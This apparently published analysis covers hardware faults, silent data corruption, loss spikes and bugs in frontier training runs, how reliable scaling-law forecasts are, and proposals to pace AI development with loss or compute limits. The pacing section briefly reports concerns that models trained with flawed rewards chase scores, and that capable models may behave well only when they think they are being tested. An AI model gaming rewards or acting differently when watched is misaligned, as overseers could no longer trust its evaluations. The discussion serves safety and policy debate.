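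Lablup's operators noticed slow servers only when one training session ran more slowly than another. They excluded suspect servers from later sessions, and three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for over half of all exclusions.

Meta finds slow GPUs by measuring how long each one spends in exchanges with the others. A slow GPU joins the exchange last, while the rest are waiting, so it spends the least time in it. Meta's tool can analyse a job with 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds. ByteRobust compares the machines' activity every 10 seconds and, after five rounds, removes the group that has stood out most often.

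### Silent data corruption

A chip can also give a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces persistent cases to wear and to manufacturing defects that testing missed. Many defects show up only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, so a chip may pass a test and then miscalculate during training. When the copies of the model average their gradients, the error spreads to all of them, and it is hard to tell from the result where it started.

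Google expected silent data corruption to affect training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. In its later run on 32,000 GPUs, Meta traced 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors to seven servers. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

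Finding the faulty machine can take much longer than replacing it. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find one, and reports that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults. At Meta, investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model jumped to values above 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and tested it.

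*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of check. Monitoring summary figures such as the loss takes little computation but may miss small errors. Recomputing a result exactly is more reliable, provided the software always performs its operations in the same order, so that any difference must come from a fault. Google used this second approach for Gemini 2.5. It replayed about 0.25% of steps because of suspected corruption, and 6% of the replays confirmed a hardware error, or about one confirmed error per 6,700 steps. The replays added only a modest amount of repeated work.

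ByteRobust uses replays to locate the faulty machine. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The system first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines and runs a reduced version of the job on each group. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, the fault is in one of those four. The system then regroups the machines so that each group contains four machines numbered six apart. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, machine 13 must be faulty, because it is the only one in both failed groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault recurs during the replay.

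An undetected error may do no harm. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 and introduced the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs. Training usually withstood occasional errors, but faults in some circuits, or with some number formats, made it diverge even at moderate error rates. The effect also depends on where the error occurs, because a wrong intermediate result is used and discarded, while a wrong gradient changes the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the size of the initial disturbance is a poor predictor of lasting damage, because some large errors fade while others bias later updates. The runs with simulated defects averaged about 1.5 GPU-hours each, too short to show what a recurring small error would do over several months.

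## Loss spikes, bugs and runs that miss their forecast

A training run can also go wrong even when every chip works correctly. The most visible sign is a loss spike, a sudden rise in the loss. Many spikes pass within a few steps, but some leave the model so much worse that engineers have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The training loss of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2022, spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, the engineers returned each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the text that had triggered it. Also in 2022, Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. Its engineers had similar problems and lowered the learning rate before restarting.

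Data is probably only part of the cause of the spikes, although skipping text as a remedy suggests that bad data caused them. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tried similar remedies on small models. Skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike. Ignoring high-loss tokens, even as few as 0.2% of all tokens, hid the spikes but made the model learn less well. They conclude that such spikes also depend on the state of the weights or the optimiser.

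### Steps that are too long

Suppose a single weight is a distance x from its best value, and the loss near that value is cx²/2, where c measures how steeply the valley curves. With a learning rate η, a plain update moves the weight to

(1 − ηc) × x

If the learning rate times the curvature, ηc, is 0.5, each step halves the weight's distance from the minimum. If ηc is 2.5, each step overshoots and leaves the weight 1.5 times as far away on the other side, so the loss grows 2.25-fold per step. The loss grows whenever ηc is above 2. The curvature changes as the weights move, so a learning rate that was safe for weeks can become too high.

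*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with a two-parameter model. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the overshooting then moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where the same learning rate is safe. This would explain why many spikes end on their own, but the paper leaves open whether spikes in large runs arise this way.

The Adam algorithm divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. When the gradients change suddenly, the average is out of date for a few steps, and the updates can be too large. *COPUS* reports such loss spikes when the batch size and learning rate increased together, and all of them passed within a few steps.

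### Attention scores that keep growing

An attention head computes a score for each earlier token by multiplying a list of numbers from the current token, the query, by a list from the earlier one, the key. The score determines the earlier token's share of the attention, or how much the head draws on it. A token whose score is 10 points higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much attention. Once scores reach the hundreds, a head may attend to one token and ignore all others, and a small change in the weights can switch it to a different token.

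Scores can grow quickly because both the query and the key depend on weights that training adjusts. If both sets of weights double, the scores quadruple. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a test run of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, in which the highest scores soon passed 1,000. The run used Muon, an update algorithm that helps a model learn more from the same text than Adam does but makes exploding scores more common.

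Existing remedies did not suit the model. Capping the score itself leaves the underlying product of query and key free to grow. Rescaling every query and key to a standard size requires the full keys, which Kimi K2's memory-saving form of attention never assembles when the model is in use. Moonshot therefore shrinks the weights, with a method called QK-Clip. After each update, the software looks up the highest score S that each head produced on the current batch. If S is above 100, it calculates

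γ = 100 / S

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. With a highest score of 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights are halved and the same text would now give a score of 100. Only a few heads need this, and the software leaves the others alone. Part of the key is common to all heads, so the software doesn't touch that part and applies the whole correction to the matching part of the query.

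Moonshot combined Muon with QK-Clip under the name MuonClip and used it to train Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The highest attention scores soon reached the cap of 100 and settled at lower values only after about 30% of the run. A single run can't show how many spikes the cap prevented, but it is good evidence that a model of this size can train smoothly with Muon.

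Clipping may not work in other designs. *Motif 3* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which clipping repeatedly shrank the key weights shared by several attention heads. Training could not restore these weights fast enough, and they eventually fell towards zero.

### Rounding errors that build up

Chen and colleagues studied a failure in which a run looks healthy for most of training, then its loss rises and never recovers. They call this a time-bomb spike and trace it to the model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

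The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so adding 300 to every score would change nothing in exact arithmetic. But BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training, keeps only about eight significant binary digits. The values it can represent are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.2 and 2.9, which makes the second twice as probable as the first. If both scores rise by 300, the computer rounds both to 302, and the tokens become equally probable.

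Adam causes such a rise. The last layer's gradients raise some tokens' scores and lower others by amounts that add up to zero, so a plain gradient update leaves the average score unchanged. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, and it rescales updates for rare tokens differently from those for common ones. The changes therefore no longer cancel, and the average drifts further the longer training continues.

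The team tested whether rounding turns this drift into a failure by training models with 28 million parameters for about 28 times as long as the Chinchilla law recommends. Models that computed the last layer entirely in 16 bits failed first. Those that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and those that used 32 bits for the last layer stayed stable. The scores grew in the 32-bit models too, so growth alone did not cause the failures.

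PaLM's developers had already found a remedy, called z-loss, which adds a penalty to the loss:

0.0001 × (ln Z)²

Here Z is the sum of e^score over all tokens. If ln Z starts near zero, a drift of 10 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but a drift of 300 would add 9. Another method subtracts the average from the last layer's weights after every step. Chen and colleagues propose training the last layer with a simpler algorithm that doesn't rescale each weight separately. All of these methods kept the rounding error small, but only the simpler algorithm prevented failure at the highest learning rate Chen and colleagues tried on 404-million-parameter models.

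A ladder of small runs could easily miss this fault. The 404-million-parameter models were trained on 240 tokens per parameter, about 12 times the Chinchilla ratio. Small runs that stop at 20 tokens per parameter could look healthy, while a full run that continues far beyond that ratio fails. But the experiments used unusually high learning rates and models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in frontier runs.

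### Outliers in the expert layers

In mixture-of-experts models, an expert that receives more tokens gets more training and improves, so it may then attract even more tokens while other experts learn little. Developers counter this by having the router add a small number to each expert's selection score. The software lowers that number when the expert is overloaded and raises it when the expert is underused.

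Training can become unstable even when the experts are balanced. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that DeepSeek-V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks. *DeepSeek-V4* describes "notable instability challenges" in training its successor, which has more than twice as many parameters, and says that rollbacks were inadequate because the spikes returned. The team found that spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the expert layers and that routing seemed to make those values worse.

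One of its remedies chooses experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, then processes the tokens with the current copy, so a sudden change in the weights can't immediately alter which experts receive the tokens. This makes training about 20% slower, so the system uses it only after detecting a spike and making a short rollback, and later returns to normal training. The other remedy limits the values inside each expert, keeping one part between −10 and 10 and preventing another from exceeding 10.

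DeepSeek says the two methods kept training stable without making the model worse, but it doesn't fully understand why they work. A developer planning an even larger model therefore can't be confident that the same limits will be enough.

### Recovery has become routine

The most detailed record from 2026 is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, which is not connected to Moonshot despite the similar model names. It covers six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases. The table counts only rollbacks of more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

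| Model | Steps kept | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Share of spikes in discarded training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 43 | 3.9 | 21% |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 13 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1.1 million | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 375 billion, first phase | 210,000 | 29 | 13.8 | 69% |
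| 375 billion, second phase | 240,000 | 11 | 4.6 | 35% |

Someone who had seen only the 32- and 36-billion-parameter runs would have expected fairly few loss spikes in a large run. Size alone doesn't explain the differences in stability, since the 7-billion model was less stable than the two larger ones below it in the table. The learning rate probably also matters. In the smallest model's run, it fell gradually and 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, while in the other runs it stayed at its peak and spikes continued until late in training.

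A program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if the loss had been too high for ten consecutive steps and much too high on at least one of them. This usually worked, but near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from step 199,500 led to another spike at nearly the same step in five of the six attempts that got that far. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed that point without trouble, but new spikes soon appeared later in the run. The program restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run through. The spikes evidently depended on the checkpoint the run restarted from, not only on the training text.

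Engineers also get little warning of a spike. The gradients grew only in the last ten steps before one, and that growth may already have been part of it.

Developers now have routine ways to keep a run going through instability, and several large runs have had hardly any. But DeepSeek's difficulties came after a smooth run, and new optimisers and designs bring new failures, so developers can't yet reliably prevent instability. Runs may also look smoother than they are because developers disclose less. The companies with the largest runs rarely publish their training curves, though developers of open models still describe their troubles in detail.

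### Bugs that small tests do not reach

Some faults depend on the number of machines rather than on the model. In the cluster that Lablup studied, a storage bottleneck appeared with 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. Training of Solar Open, the model developed there, also slowed by 22% in tokens per second, presumably per chip, when its developers went from 16 servers to 60. They had to change the parallel layout to recover the lost speed.

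OpenAI had a harder case with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model up to then. Members of the team described the work in a video the same year. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, quotes them as saying that the project began about two years earlier, with a year of preparation before the training run. The team did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk, and the researchers and system engineers began designing the model together six to nine months before launch. The run eventually took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

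Some problems remained despite the preparation. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train across several and change how it managed the run's state. The new hardware failed often at first and less often later. The team started with known issues unresolved because waiting for a perfect system would have delayed the run too long. Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT-4.5*, quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that fixing some of these issues during the run cut the estimated time to completion from something like two years to "something tangible".

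One fault crashed the run once every hundred or thousand steps, which the team could easily have dismissed as bad hardware. Engineers were also investigating several other problems with apparently different symptoms. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in a simple summation routine in PyTorch, the public software library most AI developers use. timewell.jp reports that the routine accessed the wrong part of memory, but only with certain data and along certain paths through the code. OpenAI had written its own versions of most operations and used PyTorch's only in unusual cases, so it reached a path that few other users did. Fixing the bug resolved all the open problems at once.

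A small test run could easily have missed this bug. If each chip had the same small chance of triggering it at every step, a test on a hundredth of the chips would have crashed only once in 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

### The curve as a fault detector

A bug that slightly weakens every update is hard to notice because it causes neither a crash nor a spike, and the loss still falls smoothly, only less than it should. Engineers can compare the loss with a scaling law's forecast. If the loss is clearly higher, they have reason to look for a fault before using the rest of the budget.

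To do this during a run, they need the expected loss at every stage as well as at the end. *K2-Horizon* offers a way to estimate it. The team trained four models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same text. When they divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of the run completed, the four curves nearly coincided. A developer could multiply that common curve by a larger model's forecast final loss to get its expected loss throughout the run, then compare this with the actual loss day by day. For this to work, the training settings would have to change consistently with the size of the run, as they did for these four models.

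A bug that wasted a tenth of the compute could still go unnoticed, even with a forecast as accurate as Marin's for its largest Delphi model. A 10²⁴ FLOP run that finished with a loss 1% above its forecast would be much more alarming, because on the refitted Chinchilla law a well-executed run could reach the same loss with about half the compute.

A gap between the forecast and the actual loss can also have a harmless cause. When the K2-Horizon team changed its training data between the two phases, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, partly because the new text was harder to predict and partly because the optimiser had to start afresh. OpenAI's team said about half of the signs that looked really bad during its runs turned out to be harmless. The forecast itself may also be wrong, for instance if the small models were poorly tuned. Retraining a small model with the large run's exact code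 and data is a useful check. If that model also misses its expected loss, the fault probably isn't specific to large scale.

A large run can also match its forecast and still perform worse than it should. This happens if a bug affected all the small runs in the same way, because the fitted curve already includes the bug's effect.

Some problems don't show up in the loss. During a later training stage, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and about 15 on mathematical word problems, with no spike in the loss. Both scores recovered by the next test. Engineers therefore need to watch benchmarks and hardware as well as the loss. None of the accounts here describes a bug found because the loss had missed its forecast. OpenAI noticed the summation bug because of crashes, and Moonshot noticed exploding attention scores by measuring them directly.

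### Forecasts built from runs that worked

A scaling law predicts the loss of a run that goes about as well as the runs used to fit it. Those runs are a selected group, because repeating a small run that diverges takes little compute, and researchers often try several settings and keep the best result, as in the particle-physics forecasts. The largest run usually gets one attempt, so its developer compares a single result with a curve fitted to the best of many.

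Published curves usually leave out some problems because they show only the training that led to the final model. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, explains that the team made its "clean run" by joining the surviving stretches between checkpoints. In the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model, that method leaves out 184 of 267 spikes. These spikes can be studied only because the institute also kept and published the discarded parts.

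The discarded steps also used compute that doesn't appear on the curve. The 40 rollbacks of the largest K2-Horizon model discarded at least 10,000 steps, and at most about 164,000 if every rollback was as long as the longest in its phase. That is 2% to 36% of the 450,000 steps that counted. A planner who ignores this and reads the loss off the curve for all the compute a cluster can deliver would predict too low a loss.

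Projects that fail completely are even harder to count, because a developer has little reason to report on a model it never finished. Publicly registering a forecast before the run begins, as Marin does, helps with this too, because if the run fails, outsiders can see that the forecast has no result.

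## What different planners can take from the curves

Large clusters deliver less compute than their owners reserve, and the scaling law gives an estimate of how much that matters. If a run delivers a fraction f of its planned compute, its reducible loss rises by a factor of

f^(−0.178)

where 0.178 is the compute exponent from the refitted Chinchilla law.

### The price of lost compute

A laboratory that plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs about 32,000 chips working as fast as those in Meta's Llama 3 run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. The table compares full delivery with 80% and 55% delivery. The 80% figure is the effective training time that Meta calculated for 98,000 GPUs, and 55% is slightly below the 58% goodput in Google's simulation of an adaptable synchronous run on 1.2 million chips.

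| | Full delivery | 80% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| Rise in reducible loss | – | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Total loss | 1.880 | 1.882 | 1.887 |
| Extra days to reach the planned loss | – | 23 | 74 |
| Extra cost of reaching it | – | $35 million | $114 million |

These figures assume that the laboratory shrinks the model to suit the smaller budget. If it has already fixed the model's size, it trains on fewer tokens instead, and the reducible loss rises by 4.1% or 11.9%, nearly the same as when the model shrinks.

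The uncertainty in the fit is about as large as these effects. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model had an error of 0.2%. An error of the same size would be 0.004 here, which is more than the effect of losing 20% of the compute and about half the effect of losing 45%. An error of 0.01 in the exponent shifts the forecast reducible loss by 6% after a 300-fold extrapolation. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the standard error of the irreducible loss alone is about 0.03, more than four times the larger effect in the table.

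Predicting a model's abilities from its loss adds more uncertainty. Apple's researchers fitted a formula directly to benchmark accuracy. With an exponent of 0.2, it implies that a model that would have scored 65% with its full compute would score 63.7% with 80% of that compute and 61.5% with 55%. The formula's average error was 1.5 points, which is larger than the 1.3-point drop at 80%, and there is no error figure for abilities that nobody has measured.

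### Trouble that more time does not fix

On these figures, engineering trouble mostly changes when a model is finished and what it costs. This fits the large runs with published records, in which engineers noticed most faults, repaired them and carried on. But it depends on the laboratory being able to keep the cluster for longer and on the delay being short. OpenAI's team said that GPT-4.5 at one point looked likely to take about two years. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, a run that finishes two years late competes with runs that have 36 times as much, so its developer would do better to start again.

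More time also can't help with an undetected bug, since nobody knows that the run needs extending. If a run keeps diverging, the engineers may have to lower the learning rate or change the design, and then the curve from the original small runs no longer applies.

The clearest counterexample comes from reinforcement learning, where an engineering detail determined how good the model could become. In the experiments by Khatri's group, a team that computed the last layer at lower precision could have doubled its compute and still not reached the pass rate that higher precision allowed.

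### Laboratories

A laboratory can choose a model size quite far from the best one without much harm. Under the refitted law, a model with half the best number of parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, has a reducible loss only 3% higher. Uncertainty about the best ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore less serious than it looks, and a laboratory can choose a smaller model for other reasons.

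The main reason is the cost of running the model. A model with 55% as many parameters as the compute-optimal one can match its loss if the developer uses 18% more training compute. The smaller model then needs 45% less compute for each token it processes for users. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, these savings offset the extra training compute after about 20 trillion user tokens. The break-even point probably comes sooner in practice, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

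Larger models can be much more expensive to use. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, at the end of 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large model, Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the medium-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. The newer Sonnet also beat the older Opus on a number of benchmarks.

A laboratory can't decide whether to make a run from the curve alone, because the same chips have other uses. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would have occupied around half the company's chips for three months, which You thinks "would be pretty irresponsible" when customers and researchers also need them. A laboratory should therefore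 compare the fall in loss that the scaling law predicts with what the same compute would bring in reinforcement learning, experiments and sales, which the law doesn't cover.

Laboratories have a particular reason to reserve chips for experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in the same article that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to the large run. Grok 4 may be an example of a large run without the right algorithm. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked the rivals' algorithmic improvements.

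### Investors

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that the newest large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had postponed Claude 3.5 Opus.

The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this. It wrote that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had scaled as it should, but that the company preferred to use it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As Understanding AI points out, both accounts could be true. OpenAI was already charging $200 a month for a subscription that included the strongest version of o1, so a much better model would have found buyers even at a high price. The dispute illustrates why an investor can't rely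 on loss alone, since a run can match its scaling curve exactly and still produce a model that too few customers want at its price.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that GPT-4.5 increased pretraining scale by a factor of ten and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

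The losses that OpenAI later published allow a rough check on whether the run itself fell short. Loss fell by 0.034, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.876 for GPT-4.5. A later model reached 0.76, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was reducible. With the Chinchilla exponent, ten times the compute should have removed a third of the reducible loss, or at least 0.05. GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have improved less than the law predicts. But the exponent may be different for OpenAI's code, and the company's change of tokenizer may hide some of the improvement, so this is only weak evidence that the run went badly.

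Pretraining recovered in 2026, and thezvi dates the renewed improvement at OpenAI to GPT-5.3. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden fall in loss. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years, so once it solved the problem it could apply the accumulated research and a lot of unused computing capacity at the same time. The timing fits, since Spud and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw presents this as the default explanation, not a proven one.

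An investor who concluded in 2024 that pretraining had stopped working would have been wrong by 2026, and so would one who expected the next large step within a year. The delay hurt data centre owners less than one might expect, because their chips remained useful for reinforcement learning and for serving customers. Serving customers took 44% of OpenAI's compute, according to an estimate cited in You's analysis.

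Spending commitments extend much further into the future than any tested forecast. About half of the commitments in Anthropic's prospectus fall due after 2030. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres that year, that Alphabet had raised its capital spending plans to $85 billion, and that OpenAI's deals could take its spending above $1 trillion. Even with this much building, capacity limits how fast single training runs can grow. Training a model with 100 times as much compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. Spreading the increase over three years would still require almost fivefold growth each year.

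These investments depend on total demand for computing, and the pretraining curve covers only part of that demand. If better methods let a laboratory reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, scaling laws don't predict whether it will buy fewer chips or find so many new customers that it buys more.

Developers can also decide to slow down. On November 30, 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. With effective compute growing sixfold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to losing about a fifth of a run's compute. The delay is small, but Anthropic had stated in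 its prospectus that its call for a slower pace "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Governments

A government can enforce a compute threshold before a model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, while abilities can be measured only during or after training. Lawmakers chose compute for this reason, despite its faults. The EU set its presumption of systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked it in January 2025.

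That same month, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the legislation then in preparation largely assumed that more advanced abilities come from larger pretraining runs. Companies were already turning to reasoning at the time of use, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning.

Most of the 2026 Claude models fell below the higher threshold, a worse outcome than that warning suggested. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic considers 10²⁶ too high to work on its own, and says that relying on it left the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most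 of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

How soon developers can reach the same result with a tenth of the compute depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. At the 1.9-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models, it takes 3.6 years. At the fivefold yearly average in the NanoGPT contest, it takes 17 months. If efficiency at Anthropic, including gains from reinforcement learning, is growing twelvefold a year, as METR's finding could imply, it takes 11 months. A legislature that wants a compute threshold to keep covering the same abilities would have to revise it at about these intervals, or let a regulator do so.

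A lower threshold also covers more models that nobody is worried about. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest Llama 3 model from 2024 would face the same rules as a Claude model from 2026 that scores 20 to 30 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Regulators can address this by using compute only to decide which models to examine, then basing duties on test results. McCandlish similarly wants rules to reflect what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

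SemiAnalysis's account of Claude 3.5 Opus suggests another way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer can train a large model, keep it private, and use its output to improve a smaller model that takes much less compute to train. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but this may be far less than the compute used to train the large model. A rule that covers only released models could therefore miss most of the compute that contributed to the smaller model's abilities.

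### Forecasters

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. The group's members later moved their own expected dates later, then earlier again in 2026. The contents list of thezvi's *AI #163* noted one such shortening in April. The group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 10 shortened them much more. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author with the earliest expectation gave only even odds of it happening before 2029.

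If the November view is right, the original scenario was about right and the later dates were the mistake. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal OpenAI and Google records that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete in real work, and that the gap is growing. Both could be true if AI speeds up research mainly by helping people with short tasks. Nobody can yet check the predicted date, so the revisions show what the forecasters believed but don't measure how wrong they were.

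Someone who had planned around the group's central date would have had to change the plan twice in about 18 months, by roughly two years each time. The November revision relied little on scaling laws. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and curves fitted to past training runs don't include that speedup.

The formula for dates shows which uncertainties matter most. In the earlier example, with effective compute growing sixfold a year and the target 3.9 years away, delivering only 55% of the planned compute adds four months. The disagreement about efficiency growth moves the date by 17 months. Not knowing whether the ability needs 100 or 10,000 times today's effective compute leaves a range of 2.6 to 5.1 years. For abilities that nobody has seen in a smaller model, even a hundredfold range may be too narrow. More precise loss curves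 would do little to reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the link between loss and ability.

### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki wants to use loss to limit AI development. In the OpenAI essay, he proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and stay above each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete condition for going further, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. He worries that AI-driven advances in pretraining will outpace safety research, and loss would reflect such advances whether people or machines made them.

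Loss has a clear advantage over compute for this purpose because a more efficient method lowers the loss without raising the compute. A developer can also forecast the loss from small runs and stop a large run before it crosses the limit. At a limit of 0.70, a forecast error of 1% is 0.007, so a modest margin could save the developer from paying for a run it would have to abandon.

Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding self-improvement without human oversight, but objects that a loss limit misses the abilities that reinforcement learning adds, that developers could manipulate the limit, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The best evidence for the first objection is Faisal's report that a loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, the more capable model.

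The concern about more reinforcement learning is harder to assess. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan warns that flawed reward schemes can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pretraining also showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, a limit that favours small base models with heavy later training could make models less safe. But Kaplan acknowledges that the more capable models are also better at recognising tests, so they may behave better only when they think someone is checking.

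*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of manipulating the measured loss. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. In a subtler version, a model with a true loss of 0.76 assigns a probability of one in a million to the correct token in one case out of a hundred. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Auditors would have to inspect the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover what its developer had hidden. Even honest developers might disagree about how to measure the loss of a model trained to predict several tokens at once.

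The same three authors, from the AI Futures Project, are more worried about progress that accumulates behind a limit. Suppose a limit stops larger runs for a year while methods become twice as efficient and the available compute triples. When the limit ends, a developer can increase effective compute sixfold in a single run, which would remove 27% of the reducible loss according to the Chinchilla exponent. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Lorica (2026) likewise notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

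Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, although they think other limits would work better. They argue that a delay is worth having unless the harm from the later catch-up outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that a limit that misses reinforcement learning is incomplete but not harmful. They also think a third party could easily build a shared test set, which would remove the difference in units between laboratories but not the effect of different training data. Their strongest doubt is that today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent it.

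Kaplan would measure abilities after all training is complete, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and test directly whether models can evade monitoring. Kaplan also wants to track how much AI speeds up research and to place outside auditors inside the laboratories. Another suggested measure is a waiting period before a laboratory uses a new frontier model to develop its successor. These measures cover more than loss does, but most produce results only after the developer has trained the model. They are compatible with a loss limit, and Pachocki's proposal already mentions other measurements, so the two positions are closer than the argument over a "speed limit" makes them seem.

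Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. The limit would slow experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It requires a definition of capabilities work that companies can't evade by renaming projects, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

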